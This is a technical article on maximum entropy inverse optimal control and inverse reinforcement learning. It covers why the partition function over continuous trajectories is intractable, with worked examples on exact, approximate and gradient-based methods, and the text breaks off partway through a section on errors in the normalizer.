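# Intractable partition functions in maximum entropy inverse optimal control over continuous trajectories

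## How demonstrations are modelled, and what the normalizer does

Maximum entropy inverse optimal control is a method for inferring what a person wants from the way they move. In a typical robotics case, someone guides a robot arm by hand through a task, such as sliding a box across a table. The software then has to infer the person's objective, which might be to keep the box on the table, keep the arm low, finish quickly, or some mixture. Ordinary optimal control starts with a known objective and finds the movement that best serves it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use "inverse optimal control" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as two names for the same problem, and point out that it has no unique answer. Any demonstration is optimal under a reward of zero for everything, and also under many less trivial rewards.

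The maximum entropy approach is to find a reward under which the observed movement would have been likely. This requires a full probability distribution over movements for each candidate reward, and computing that distribution means dividing by a total over every movement the person could have made. For continuous movements, that total is an integral that can almost never be computed exactly, and researchers disagree about what to use in its place.

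### The model

A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of states and controls in one movement, from the first time step to the last, including joint positions, the pose of the box and the velocity commands. If the dynamics are known and deterministic, the starting state and the controls determine the rest of the trajectory. A demonstration is a trajectory that the person produced. The reward R(τ, θ), with unknown parameters θ, assigns a score to each trajectory. Control engineers usually write a cost, which is minus the reward. Very often the reward is a weighted sum, R(τ, θ) = θ·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) lists features of the movement (such as the arm's height above the table or the tilt of a cup) and θ holds their weights.

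People are imperfect teachers. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, give the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry a glass of water and has neither the time nor the skill to orchestrate every joint. The usual model therefore makes better trajectories exponentially more likely, without ruling out the others:

P(τ | θ) = exp(β R(τ, θ)) / Z(θ)

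The normalizer, or partition function, Z(θ) is the total of exp(β R) over all possible trajectories. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours higher rewards. At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely. As β goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on the best trajectories. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) observe in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a demonstration in this limit amounts to a set of hard constraints requiring its reward to be at least as high as that of every alternative. Designers often set β by hand. If the reward is a weighted sum with weights θ, only the product βθ enters the formula, so fixing β only fixes the scale of θ.

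### Where the exponential comes from

The formula began as a theory of choice among a few distinct options. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choice probabilities, which Yellott (1977) restates formally in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. The axiom is equivalent to a ratio rule in which each option i has a positive desirability vᵢ and is chosen with probability vᵢ divided by the sum of the desirabilities of all available options. The odds between two options therefore don't depend on which other options are available. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the rule's path to robotics. If the options are trajectories and desirability is exp(reward), the rule becomes the model above with β = 1.

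One justification for using an exponential, rather than some other increasing function, comes from random noise. Suppose an independent random disturbance shifts the reward of each option, and the person takes the option with the highest resulting reward. If the disturbances follow the double exponential distribution, which is skewed, the choice probabilities obey Luce's rule exactly, with desirability exponential in reward. Yellott, who credits that result to Holman and Marley, proved that no other distribution of independent noise gives Luce's rule once people choose among three options as well as two. Under this interpretation, β is the inverse of the noise's spread.

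Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration, such as guiding a robot arm, as an implicit choice from all the trajectories the person could have shown. They admit that this is risky, since nobody observes that set and the designer may specify it incorrectly. Bobu and colleagues doubt that the choice rule suits continuous spaces.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same formula without any psychology of choice. (They soon used the name "inverse optimal control" too, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*.) They started from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 result that if the true reward is a weighted sum of features, a learner whose average features match the demonstrator's will earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average features, so Ziebart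 and colleagues picked the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, because any other would express preferences that the features give no reason for. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a more formal defence, which is that this choice minimises the expected log loss if an adversary picks the true distribution from those consistent with the data.

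The derivation is short. Write Φ̄ for the average features of the demonstrations. Maximise the entropy −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), subject to Σ p(τ)Φ(τ) = Φ̄ and Σ p(τ) = 1. Attach multipliers θ to the feature constraint and μ to the sum-to-one constraint, differentiate with respect to p(τ), and set the result to zero:

−log p(τ) − 1 + θ·Φ(τ) + μ = 0

p(τ) = exp(θ·Φ(τ)) · exp(μ − 1)

The probabilities sum to one only if exp(1 − μ) equals Σ exp(θ·Φ(τ)), which is Z(θ) with β = 1. So the reward weights are the multipliers that enforce feature matching, and the normalizer comes from the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) uses the same derivation but minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference distribution q(τ). The result is q(τ) exp(R(τ, θ)) / Z(θ), which reduces to the formula above if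 q is uniform.

This model requires deterministic dynamics. Gleave and Toyer show that simply multiplying in the transition probabilities gives wrong predictions when transitions are random. Suppose a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and ends in disaster the other half. The naive formula treats the lucky outcome as something the person can choose, at a fixed penalty of log 2. The model can therefore predict that people will take the risky shortcut when they would in fact take the longer route.

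### What dividing by Z does

Suppose the arm can make only three movements, and there are two candidate rewards. Under θ₁, the person cares about keeping the box in contact with the table. Under θ₂, they want to get it away from the near side quickly. Let β = 1. The person slides the box across, which earns a reward of 2 under both.

| Movement | R under θ₁ | exp(R) | R under θ₂ | exp(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
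| Slide the box across | 2 | 7.39 | 2 | 7.39 |
| Lift it across | 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 7.39 |
| Shove it off the far edge | 0 | 1.00 | 3 | 20.09 |
| Z(θ) | | 9.39 | | 34.86 |
| P(slide given θ) | | 0.79 | | 0.21 |

The demonstration scores 7.39 under both objectives, so the score alone does not favour either one. Dividing by Z makes the demonstration 3.7 times as probable under θ₁ as under θ₂. Someone with objective θ₂ had a better movement available and another equally good one, so sliding would have been an odd choice. A larger β makes the same demonstration stronger evidence. At β = 3, its probability is 0.995 under θ₁ and 0.045 under θ₂, a ratio of 22.

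The evidence also depends on movements the person could have made but didn't. If a wall at the far edge made the shove impossible, the factor at β = 1 would drop from 3.7 to 1.8, even though the person did the same thing. Hoegerman and Losey describe the normalizer as supplying a sense of scale. This is necessary because only differences in reward between trajectories carry information about what the person wants. For example, adding 10 to every reward under θ₂ multiplies both the slide's score and Z(θ₂) by about 22,000, so the slide's probability stays at 0.21.

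It also matters that the comparison covers whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. Normalizing over whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Normalizing separately at each junction gives the lone route one half and the other two a quarter each, purely because of where the road forks. On GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the most likely route under the whole-route model shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took, a modest gain over 77.30% for the junction-by-junction model. A prediction based on travel time achieved 72.38%. To save computation, Ziebart and colleagues compared each trip with a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones, so these results depended on a hand-picked set of alternatives.

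### Likelihood and posterior

Given N independent demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N, the average log-likelihood of θ is

ℓ(θ) = (β/N) Σᵢ R(τᵢ, θ) − log Z(θ)

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) uses the same objective in cost form for robot control, with β = 1, minimising the average cost of the demonstrations plus log Z. Ziebart and colleagues note that, for weighted-sum rewards, the θ that maximises this likelihood is also the θ from the entropy derivation. If the reward is a neural network, the likelihood still makes sense but the feature-matching argument no longer justifies it, though Gleave and Toyer say that it seems to work well in practice.

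Maximum likelihood returns a single θ. The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior P(θ) and returns a distribution over rewards, which is useful if the robot should know how unsure it is. With D for the set of demonstrations:

P(θ | D) = (1/C) · P(θ) · exp(β Σᵢ R(τᵢ, θ)) / Z(θ)ᴺ

Here C is the integral of everything to the right of 1/C over all possible θ. The posterior therefore contains two separate integrals, one over trajectories inside Z(θ) and one over rewards inside C, and Hoegerman and Losey call the problem "doubly intractable" for that reason. (Notation can mislead here: Jeon and colleagues write Z for the constant C.)

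The integral over rewards, C, is much less troublesome than Z(θ) because it is the same for every θ. Standard Markov chain Monte Carlo methods explore the posterior by repeatedly taking the ratio of its values at two settings of θ, so C cancels. Z(θ) generally differs between the two settings, so it does not cancel. It is also raised to the power N, so an error in the ratio of two normalizers compounds with every extra demonstration.

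### Continuous movements and the squared-control example

A real arm can make infinitely many movements, so the sum becomes an integral and P(τ | θ) becomes a probability density:

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β R(τ, θ)) dτ

Finn and colleagues call computing the partition function the main computational challenge of the method. Writing the integral with dτ involves a modelling decision, because it requires choosing a reference measure, which sets how much volume each region of trajectory space has. This measure has the same role as Snoswell and colleagues' q. With deterministic dynamics, a common choice is to measure volume uniformly over the controls.

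One example is simple enough to work out completely by hand. Let a movement consist of controls u, each a single real number (a push to the left or right, say), and let the person dislike effort, with reward −θu²/2 for each control and β = 1. A large θ means a strong dislike of big pushes. The density of each control is proportional to exp(−θu²/2), a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/θ, and its normalizer is

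Z(θ) = √(2π/θ)

For a movement with T controls the normalizer is this number to the power T. Now suppose the demonstrated controls have a mean square of 0.25. The average log-likelihood per control is

ℓ(θ) = −0.125 θ + ½ log θ − ½ log 2π

The term −0.125 θ is the demonstrations' score, which falls as θ grows. The other two terms together are −log Z(θ), which rises as θ grows because a stronger penalty on effort shrinks the total over all alternatives. The sum of all three terms is −1.04 at θ = 1 and −1.53 at θ = 16, and it reaches its maximum of −0.73 at θ = 4. Feature matching also gives θ = 4, since the model's mean square is 1/θ and the demonstrated mean square is 1/4.

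Here even the integral over rewards has a closed form. With a flat prior over positive θ, ten demonstrated controls give a posterior with mean 4.8 and standard deviation 2.0. With a hundred controls that have the same mean square, the posterior mean is 4.1 and the standard deviation is 0.6.

The reference measure matters even in a case this small. Measuring the controls in different units multiplies Z(θ) by the same constant for every θ, so the estimate of θ doesn't change. But if volume were counted uniformly in u³ instead of u, large pushes would take up more of the space, and Z(θ) would fall off as θ to the power −3/2. The same demonstrations would then give θ = 12, an inferred dislike of effort three times as strong, because the person would have passed up many more large pushes.

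## Why the integral over trajectories cannot be computed, and when it can

The integral in the squared-control example was easy to compute because each control appeared only in its own term of the reward. In a real arm movement, a torque at the start changes the arm's position at every later step, which changes the reward for each later torque. The integral therefore doesn't split into separate factors.

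Suppose the arm has seven joints and the movement lasts 100 time steps. With known deterministic dynamics, the starting state and one torque per joint per step determine the whole movement, so Z(θ) is an integral over 700 variables. Approximating it by summing exp(βR) over a grid with ten values per torque would take 10⁷⁰⁰ evaluations for every θ tried. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, consider exact computation practical only in small, discrete domains, and impossible if the dynamics are unknown.

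### Working backwards over states

A grid over whole movements repeats a lot of work. If two movements bring the arm and the box to the same state at step 50, the same continuations are open to both, and the grid adds them up twice. Dynamic programming adds them up once per state. Write r(x, u) for the reward of applying control u in state x, and F(x, u) for the state that follows, and let β = 1. Set V to zero after the last step, then work backwards:

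Qₜ(x, u) = r(x, u) + Vₜ₊₁(F(x, u))

Vₜ(x) = log ∫ exp(Qₜ(x, u)) du

Here exp(Vₜ(x)) is the total of exp(reward) over every way of continuing from x at step t. At the first step this covers every possible movement, so Z(θ) = exp(V₁(x₀)). These recursive equations are called the soft Bellman equations, and *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) contains the same recursion for continuous controls. The ordinary Bellman equation, which finds the best movement, takes a maximum over u instead of the log of an integral. The soft recursion also gives the model distribution, because the density of control u in state x is exp(Qₜ(x, u) − Vₜ(x)). Software can therefore sample movements forwards, one control at a time.

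The 700-dimensional integral has become 100 rounds of seven-dimensional ones, but each round needs an integral for every state. In *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control for Learning Robot Manipulation from Demonstration*, Byravan, Montfort and colleagues give the number of operations for discrete problems as the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps. The state of the arm and the box has 26 dimensions: seven joint angles, seven joint velocities, six numbers for the box's position and orientation, and six for its velocity. Ten values per dimension make 10²⁶ cells, and ten values per torque make 10⁷ controls to try in each cell, so 100 steps take 10³⁵ evaluations. At 10¹⁸ evaluations per second, this would take about three billion years for a single θ.

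Dynamic programming makes long movements tractable, but it does not help when the state has many dimensions. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) describes the computation as exponential in the dimension of the state. *Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control* (Monfort, 2017) describes an exception: if the reward depends on the state only through a few linear combinations of its coordinates, the recursion can run in that smaller space without loss. Few tasks with complicated features meet this condition.

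Exact computation has been less common than one might expect, even in small discrete problems. Snoswell and colleagues found that the algorithms published by Ziebart and colleagues only approximated the visit probabilities needed for learning, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. The exact algorithm by Snoswell and colleagues sums over the ways of reaching each state as well as the ways of continuing from it. It improved the learned rewards in their experiments, and its running time grows linearly with the length of the longest demonstration.

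### Linear dynamics and quadratic cost

There is one important continuous case in which the recursion never needs a grid. If the next state is a linear function of the current state and control, and the cost is quadratic, then the total cost is a quadratic function of all the controls together. Stack the n controls into a vector u. Let û be the best controls, m the minimum cost, and H the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. Then

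cost(u) = m + ½ (u − û)ᵀ H (u − û)

and exp(−cost) is an unnormalised Gaussian, whose integral is

Z = exp(−m) · (2π)^(n/2) / √det H

For a small example, take a state that moves by exactly the control applied, xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + uₜ, starting from x₀ = 1. There are two steps, and the person wants to stay near zero without much effort, so the cost is ½(x₁² + x₂² + u₁² + u₂²). Substituting x₁ = 1 + u₁ and x₂ = 1 + u₁ + u₂ and setting both derivatives to zero gives

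3u₁ + u₂ = −2

u₁ + 2u₂ = −1

The solution is û = (−0.6, −0.2), which takes the state from 1 to 0.4 and then to 0.2, at a cost of 0.3. The coefficients on the left are the Hessian, [[3, 1], [1, 2]], and its determinant is 5. Therefore

Z = (2π/√5) · exp(−0.3) ≈ 2.08

The backward recursion gives the same value. At the second step, the integral over u₂ of exp(−½((x₁ + u₂)² + u₂²)) is √π · exp(−x₁²/4). So V₂(x₁) is a constant minus x₁²/4, and the best second control is −x₁/2. Substituting V₂ into the first step leaves an integral over u₁ alone, of √π · exp(−¾(1 + u₁)² − ½u₁²), which equals √π · √(4π/5) · exp(−0.3) ≈ 2.08.

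In any linear-quadratic problem, the value function V is quadratic in the state at every step. With 26 state dimensions, a quadratic function has 378 coefficients, whereas a grid with ten cells per dimension has 10²⁶ cells. Monfort used this closed form to predict people's intentions in real time as they did household tasks.

Robot tasks seldom satisfy the assumptions. Byravan and colleagues give the example of obstacles. An arm may go around one on the left or on the right, which makes two separate groups of good movements, but a Gaussian has only one peak. Levine and Koltun also use the Gaussian formula on nonlinear problems, as an approximation around each demonstration.

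### Linearly solvable problems

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, changed the control problem so that the recursion becomes linear. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) In their version the system has passive dynamics p(x′ | x), which describe how it moves if nobody controls it. The person doesn't pick an action. Instead they choose the distribution of the next state directly, and pay a state cost q(x) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their chosen distribution from the passive one. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x onwards, and define the desirability z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Minimising over the chosen distribution turns the Bellman equation into

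z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′)

with the sum over next states x′. This is a system of linear equations. The probability of a whole trajectory under optimal control is its passive probability times exp(−total state cost), divided by z(x₀), so the desirability of the starting state is the normalizer. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning turns out to be the special case with uniform passive dynamics.

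Solving for z still takes one equation per state, so linearity alone doesn't prevent exponential growth. The larger gain comes from learning v instead of the cost. Once v is known, the probability of an observed transition from x to x′ is p(x′ | x)z(x′) divided by the sum of the same expression over the possible next states, so the only remaining normalizer covers a single step. The negative log-likelihood is convex in v, and the linear equation then gives the cost as q(x) = v(x) + log Σ p(x′ | x) exp(−v(x′)). On grid worlds with obstacles, this gave Dvijotham and Todorov the same answer as the maximum entropy method, about 20 times faster. Although the data came from an ordinary control problem rather than a linearly solvable one, the learned policy had a cost only 6% above the optimum on their grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on their grid of size 40.

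In large problems the software has to build v from features, which loses some of the appeal of learning a reward. A designer can often say what matters in a task, such as the tilt of a cup, but it is much harder to say which features the total future cost depends on. Levine and Koltun object that such features don't carry over from one domain to another. Dvijotham and Todorov found that they had to adapt the features during learning in continuous spaces. Their continuous version also requires random disturbances to act through the same channels as the controls, and it ties the control cost to the size of the noise. These assumptions may be reasonable for a motor with noisy torque, but not for a box that slips on the table.

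### Graphs and regression

Another option is to keep the original problem and approximate V. The simplest way is to replace the continuous space with a graph. For a seven-joint arm reaching across a table, Byravan and colleagues sampled 210,000 arm postures around the straight line from start to goal and joined each to its 15 nearest neighbours. They then replaced every demonstration with a nearby path on the graph and ran the discrete recursion. A regular grid with that many points would have fewer than six values per joint and would leave out velocities.

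When a linear-quadratic model smoothed the graph paths, the arm succeeded in 90% and 88% of withheld scenes on two reaching tasks. When it had to carry a can without spilling, it succeeded in only 66%, and in 45% without the smoothing. Byravan and colleagues suspect that the graph was too sparse to represent small changes in tilt. They also acknowledge that the number of nodes needed still grows exponentially with dimension.

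On a graph, one can at least bound the error in Z. *Softstar* (Monfort, Lake and colleagues) starts from a matrix A with exp(−cost) as the entry for each edge and zeros elsewhere. Each power of A sums the weights of paths of one length, so A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹ if it converges, covers every path. Inverting the matrix takes a lot of computation, so Softstar instead searches outwards from the start, expanding the most promising states first. Any path it hasn't counted must leave the explored region through its boundary, so a lower bound on the remaining cost from there limits how much those paths can add to Z.

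The speed depends heavily on that lower bound. On a random graph with 20,000 states, Monfort's search took over 26 minutes with no lower bound and about one second with a bound at 75% or more of the true value. Exact inversion took over 10 minutes. The one-second figure is optimistic because Monfort made those bounds by scaling down the exact answer, which nobody has in a real problem.

*Approximate MaxEnt Inverse Optimal Control and Its Application for Mental Simulation of Human Interactions* (Huang, Farahmand and colleagues, 2015) replaces the table of values with regression. The algorithm takes a sample of transitions and works backwards through time. At each step it fits a function Q̂ₜ to the targets r + V̂ₜ₊₁(x′), where V̂ₜ₊₁ comes from the function fitted just before. The fitted functions give a value for any state, including those outside the sample. The algorithm then simulates movements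 forwards to estimate the model's average features.

They also proved a finite-sample bound on the excess loss, which is how much worse the learned θ scores than the θ from an exact computation with unlimited demonstrations. Let n be the number of demonstrations, λ the strength of a penalty on large θ, and ε the combined error from regression and simulation. Leaving out factors for the length of the movement and the size of the features, the excess loss is with high probability at most of the order of

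1/(λn) + ε/(λ√n) + ε²/λ

More demonstrations shrink the first two terms but not the third, so θ may remain inaccurate if the error in the approximation persists.

The simulation part of ε falls as one over the square root of the number of simulated movements, whatever the dimension. The regression part is harder to reduce in high dimensions. For a function on D dimensions with k derivatives, the best possible error from m samples falls as m to the power −k/(2k + D). With k = 2, halving the error takes 8 times as many samples when D = 2 and about 33,000 times as many when D = 26. The bound also assumes a finite set of actions and contains the square of their number. Seven torques with ten values each give 10⁷ actions, so the square is 10¹⁴. The bound diverges if the sampled transitions miss states that the learned policy visits.

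These are worst-case figures, and real value functions may be much easier to fit. Huang and colleagues applied the method to videos of two people interacting, with 819 numbers describing each pose, and reported accurate predictions of one person's reactions to the other. This suggests the regression found usable structure in that problem, but it doesn't show how close the estimate of Z was, since nobody could compute the exact value. Monfort adds that simulating movements takes long enough to cancel much of the time saved.

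### When the integral is infinite or depends on the coordinates

So far Z has been finite but hard to compute, but it can also be infinite. In the two-step example, if the person cares only about ending near zero, the cost is ½x₂². The second control can then undo any first control, however large, so the cost is the same along a whole line of movements. The Hessian becomes [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has determinant zero, and Z is infinite. In general, Z diverges whenever the cost is flat along a direction in which the controls can grow without limit. In the squared-control example, this happens at θ = 0.

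Limits on the controls make Z finite, but they also affect the estimate of θ. In the squared-control example, suppose the motor can only produce controls between −1 and 1. The demonstrated mean square is still 0.25, but the best-fitting θ falls from 4 to about 2.1. The absence of larger controls no longer counts as evidence that the person avoids them, because the motor couldn't have produced them. Setting such a limit for numerical convenience therefore changes the estimate.

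The partition function can also diverge when trajectories have no length limit. On a graph where every node has 15 neighbours and every step has a cost of 2.5, each extra step multiplies the number of paths by 15 and the weight of each path by exp(−2.5), about 0.082. The total weight of paths of a given length therefore grows by a factor of about 1.23 with each step, and the sum over all lengths diverges, even though every step has a positive cost and the lowest-cost path is short. Monfort and colleagues identify this as a separate way for the model to fail that doesn't occur in ordinary shortest-path planning. Gleave and Toyer note that the distribution can also be undefined over an infinite horizon without discounting.

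Even a finite Z depends on the reference measure, as the switch from u to u³ showed. More generally, suppose coordinates w describe the same movements as the controls u. A small region of volume du has volume |det(∂w/∂u)| du in w, where det(∂w/∂u) is the Jacobian determinant. Integrating over w is therefore equivalent to adding log |det(∂w/∂u)| to the reward and integrating over u. If the determinant is constant, it cancels from the probabilities. In the two-step example, integrating over the states x₁ and x₂ gives the same 2.08 as integrating over the controls, because the determinant is 1.

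For a jointed arm, the Jacobian determinant relating torques to accelerations generally isn't constant. Torques produce accelerations through a mass matrix M that depends on the arm's posture, since an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. Counting volume uniformly over accelerations instead of torques adds −log det M to the reward at every step, which creates an unintended preference for some postures over others. If the reward has features for posture, the learned θ will partly compensate for this preference.

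The analyst has to choose a measure, because the mathematics doesn't determine a correct one. Snoswell and colleagues at least make this choice explicit through a reference distribution q. They show that relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which others had developed as a separate method, is the same model with a baseline policy built into q. So q describes how the person would move without preferences, and the analyst should be able to defend it as a description of that behavior. Dvijotham and Todorov argue that uniform passive dynamics are a poor choice for physical systems, because people exploit the natural motion of those systems. The designer of a graph method also chooses a measure, since regions with more sampled nodes contain more paths.

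### Random dynamics

If the same control can lead to different next states, the recursion has to combine their values somehow. There are two candidates:

Whole-trajectory model: Q(x, u) = r(x, u) + log E[exp(V(x′))]

Causal entropy model: Q(x, u) = r(x, u) + E[V(x′)]

The whole-trajectory version is the naive formula from earlier, which multiplies in the transition probabilities. To quantify its mistake about the shortcut, suppose the safe route has reward 0 and the shortcut is equally likely to end in early arrival, with reward 3, or a crash, with reward −100. The whole-trajectory model gives the safe route a weight of 1, early arrival a weight of ½·exp(3), or about 10, and the crash a weight of almost 0. It therefore predicts early arrival 91% of the time, although even a driver who always takes the shortcut would arrive early only half the time. In the causal model, the shortcut's value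 is the average of its outcomes, −48.5, and the probability of taking it is about 10⁻²¹.

The difference can reverse the sign of an inferred reward. Suppose nine people in ten take the safe route, and the analyst knows the penalty for a crash but not the reward for arriving early. The whole-trajectory model fits this with an early-arrival reward of −1.5, which implies that people dislike arriving early. The causal model gives +95.6, because one person in ten would accept an even chance of crashing only if the reward were very large.

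Ziebart's remedy, maximum causal entropy, maximises only the entropy of the person's choices, given what they know at each step. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is this causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". Maximising the sum favours actions simply because their results are unpredictable. Under maximum causal entropy, V₁(x₀) replaces log Z as the normalizing term in the average log-likelihood if the demonstrated transitions occur at their true frequencies.

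The whole-trajectory model is still used. Gammelli and colleagues present it for random environments in their 2026 textbook. Snoswell and colleagues derived it rigorously as the feature-matching distribution closest to what the dynamics alone would produce. This answers the complaint that the formula rested on a heuristic, but the difficulty with the shortcut remains, because the closest distribution may be one that no person could bring about. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) makes the same point formally by noting that the solution need not factor into a policy and the true dynamics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise attributes the risk-seeking policies to inferred transitions that favour good outcomes.

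The whole-trajectory model would be right for linearly solvable problems, where the person can change the transition probabilities and incurs a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original ones. Turning even odds into certainty incurs a penalty of log 2, exactly the penalty that the model applies to the lucky shortcut. People cannot change the probabilities of most physical randomness in this way, so the causal model is the better default.

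When the dynamics are deterministic, each control leads to a single next state, so both formulas for Q reduce to r(x, u) + V(x′) and the two models coincide, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes. Guided cost learning and many other methods for continuous movements assume determinism for this reason, which leaves the size of the integral as their remaining problem.

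## The gradient, and which errors in the normalizer matter

Learning θ means finding changes in θ that raise the log-likelihood, which requires the gradient of log Z(θ) but not the value of Z(θ). That gradient is an average over trajectories drawn from the model distribution.

### Differentiating log Z

By the chain rule, ∇log Z(θ) = ∇Z(θ) / Z(θ), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Neither the set of trajectories nor the reference measure depends on θ, so if Z is finite around θ one can differentiate inside the integral:

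∇Z(θ) = ∫ β ∇R(τ, θ) exp(β R(τ, θ)) dτ

Dividing by Z(θ) turns exp(βR) into the model's probability density P(τ | θ):

∇log Z(θ) = β ∫ ∇R(τ, θ) P(τ | θ) dτ = β E_θ[∇R(τ, θ)]

Here E_θ is the average over the model distribution at the current θ. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

∇ℓ(θ) = β ( (1/N) Σᵢ ∇R(τᵢ, θ) − E_θ[∇R(τ, θ)] )

The first term is the average reward gradient over the demonstrations, and the second is the average under the model. A step along ∇ℓ raises the reward of the demonstrated movements relative to the movements the model currently predicts, and learning stops when the two averages are equal. In the squared-control example, ∇R is −u²/2 and the model's mean square is 1/θ, so the gradient is −0.125 + 1/(2θ). It equals 0.375 at θ = 1, zero at θ = 4 and −0.094 at θ = 16.

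*From Physics to Statistics* (2026) traces both the term "partition function" and the technique of differentiating its logarithm to statistical mechanics. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the technique to continuous control sequences, using a model that includes a baseline distribution. The baseline doesn't depend on θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero, but like any reference measure, it still affects the model's average.

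A similar result holds for random dynamics under the causal entropy model. Gleave and Toyer differentiate the soft Bellman equations and find that the gradient of V in a state is the model's average of the sum of ∇r and the gradient of V in the next state. Applying this repeatedly until the end of the movement gives the model's average of the total reward gradient.

### Feature matching and convexity

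If the reward is a weighted sum θ·Φ(τ), then ∇R is Φ(τ), and the gradient becomes β(Φ̄ − E_θ[Φ]). Setting it to zero recovers the feature-matching condition from the entropy derivation. If the arm stays lower in the demonstrations than in the model's movements, the next update lowers the reward weight on height.

Differentiating once more shows how the model's average features respond to the weights:

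∂E_θ[Φᵢ]/∂θⱼ = β (E_θ[ΦᵢΦⱼ] − E_θ[Φᵢ] E_θ[Φⱼ])

The bracket is the covariance of features i and j, so the matrix of second derivatives of log Z is β² times the covariance matrix of the features. In any direction v, the curvature is β² times the variance of v·Φ, which can't be negative. Log Z is therefore convex and the log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum of the log-likelihood is a global maximum. In the squared-control example, the curvature of log Z is 1/(2θ²), which is the variance of −u²/2.

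The maximum may not be unique. Suppose one feature is the fraction of the movement spent left of the table's centre and another is the fraction spent right of it. The two always sum to one, so adding the same number to both weights doesn't change the likelihood. *The Score Kalman Filter* (2026) shows that, in general, log Z is strictly convex once you remove the directions in which the features are constant. The map from weights to average features is then one-to-one, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains, so at most one set of weights can match the demonstrations.

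The likelihood may also have no finite maximum. If someone holds a cup perfectly upright in every demonstration, no finite penalty weight on tilt brings the model's average tilt to zero, so the weight grows without limit.

With a neural network reward, the log-likelihood is no longer guaranteed to be concave. The second derivatives of R with respect to the parameters no longer vanish, and their average over the demonstrations minus their average under the model can have either sign. The gradient formula still holds, but following it may lead to a local maximum.

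### A control problem inside the learning loop

The demonstrations' average is easy to compute from recorded data, but the model's average covers movements that nobody recorded, and their distribution changes whenever θ does. Each update to the reward therefore requires working out how a person with the current reward would behave, which is itself a control problem. Gleave and Toyer's basic algorithm solves the soft Bellman equations for the current θ, runs the resulting policy forwards to get its average features, takes one gradient step, and starts again. For the arm and box, the grid method would have to repeat its 10³⁵ evaluations at every update. If the demonstrations start in different states or take place in different scenes, each case also has its own normalizer and control problem.

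Economists had the same nested problem when they began to estimate preferences from sequences of choices. In the method John Rust proposed in 1987, an inner loop solves the Bellman equation and an outer loop adjusts the parameters. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this approach as statistically right but computationally difficult. It is still feasible in small grid worlds. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) recompute Z at every gradient step on a grid of 36 cells. Finn and colleagues considered even an approximate inner-loop solution impractical for their robots.

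One way to save computation is to solve the inner problem only partially. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 2022 method by Zeng and others that alternates a single policy improvement with a single reward update. This method provably converges, and for weighted-sum rewards it reaches the best value. But *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) points out that the method doesn't guarantee that the likelihood improves at each step. The paper's alternative does, but only if the policy is computed exactly.

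Sevriukov and colleagues instead calculate how the trained policy changes with the reward, which normally requires inverting a very large matrix of second derivatives. They proved that when the inner problem is solved exactly, this matrix is proportional to the policy's Fisher information matrix, which software can estimate from sampled movements and store in compressed form. Away from the exact solution, the Fisher matrix gives only an approximation. Their method produced competitive policies on a pole-balancing task and a linear-quadratic one.

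*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (September 2026) still called the loop a major bottleneck and proposed training each component only once, in sequence.

The inner loop doesn't have to return a precise average, though. In *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) estimate the gradient from a few sampled movements per update. If the samples come from the model distribution, the estimate is noisy but right on average. The noise cancels over many updates with suitably shrinking steps, but a systematic error does not.

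### Which errors bias the estimate

Suppose the software uses an estimate Ẑ(θ) in place of Z(θ), and write the error on a log scale as

e(θ) = log Ẑ(θ) − log Z(θ)

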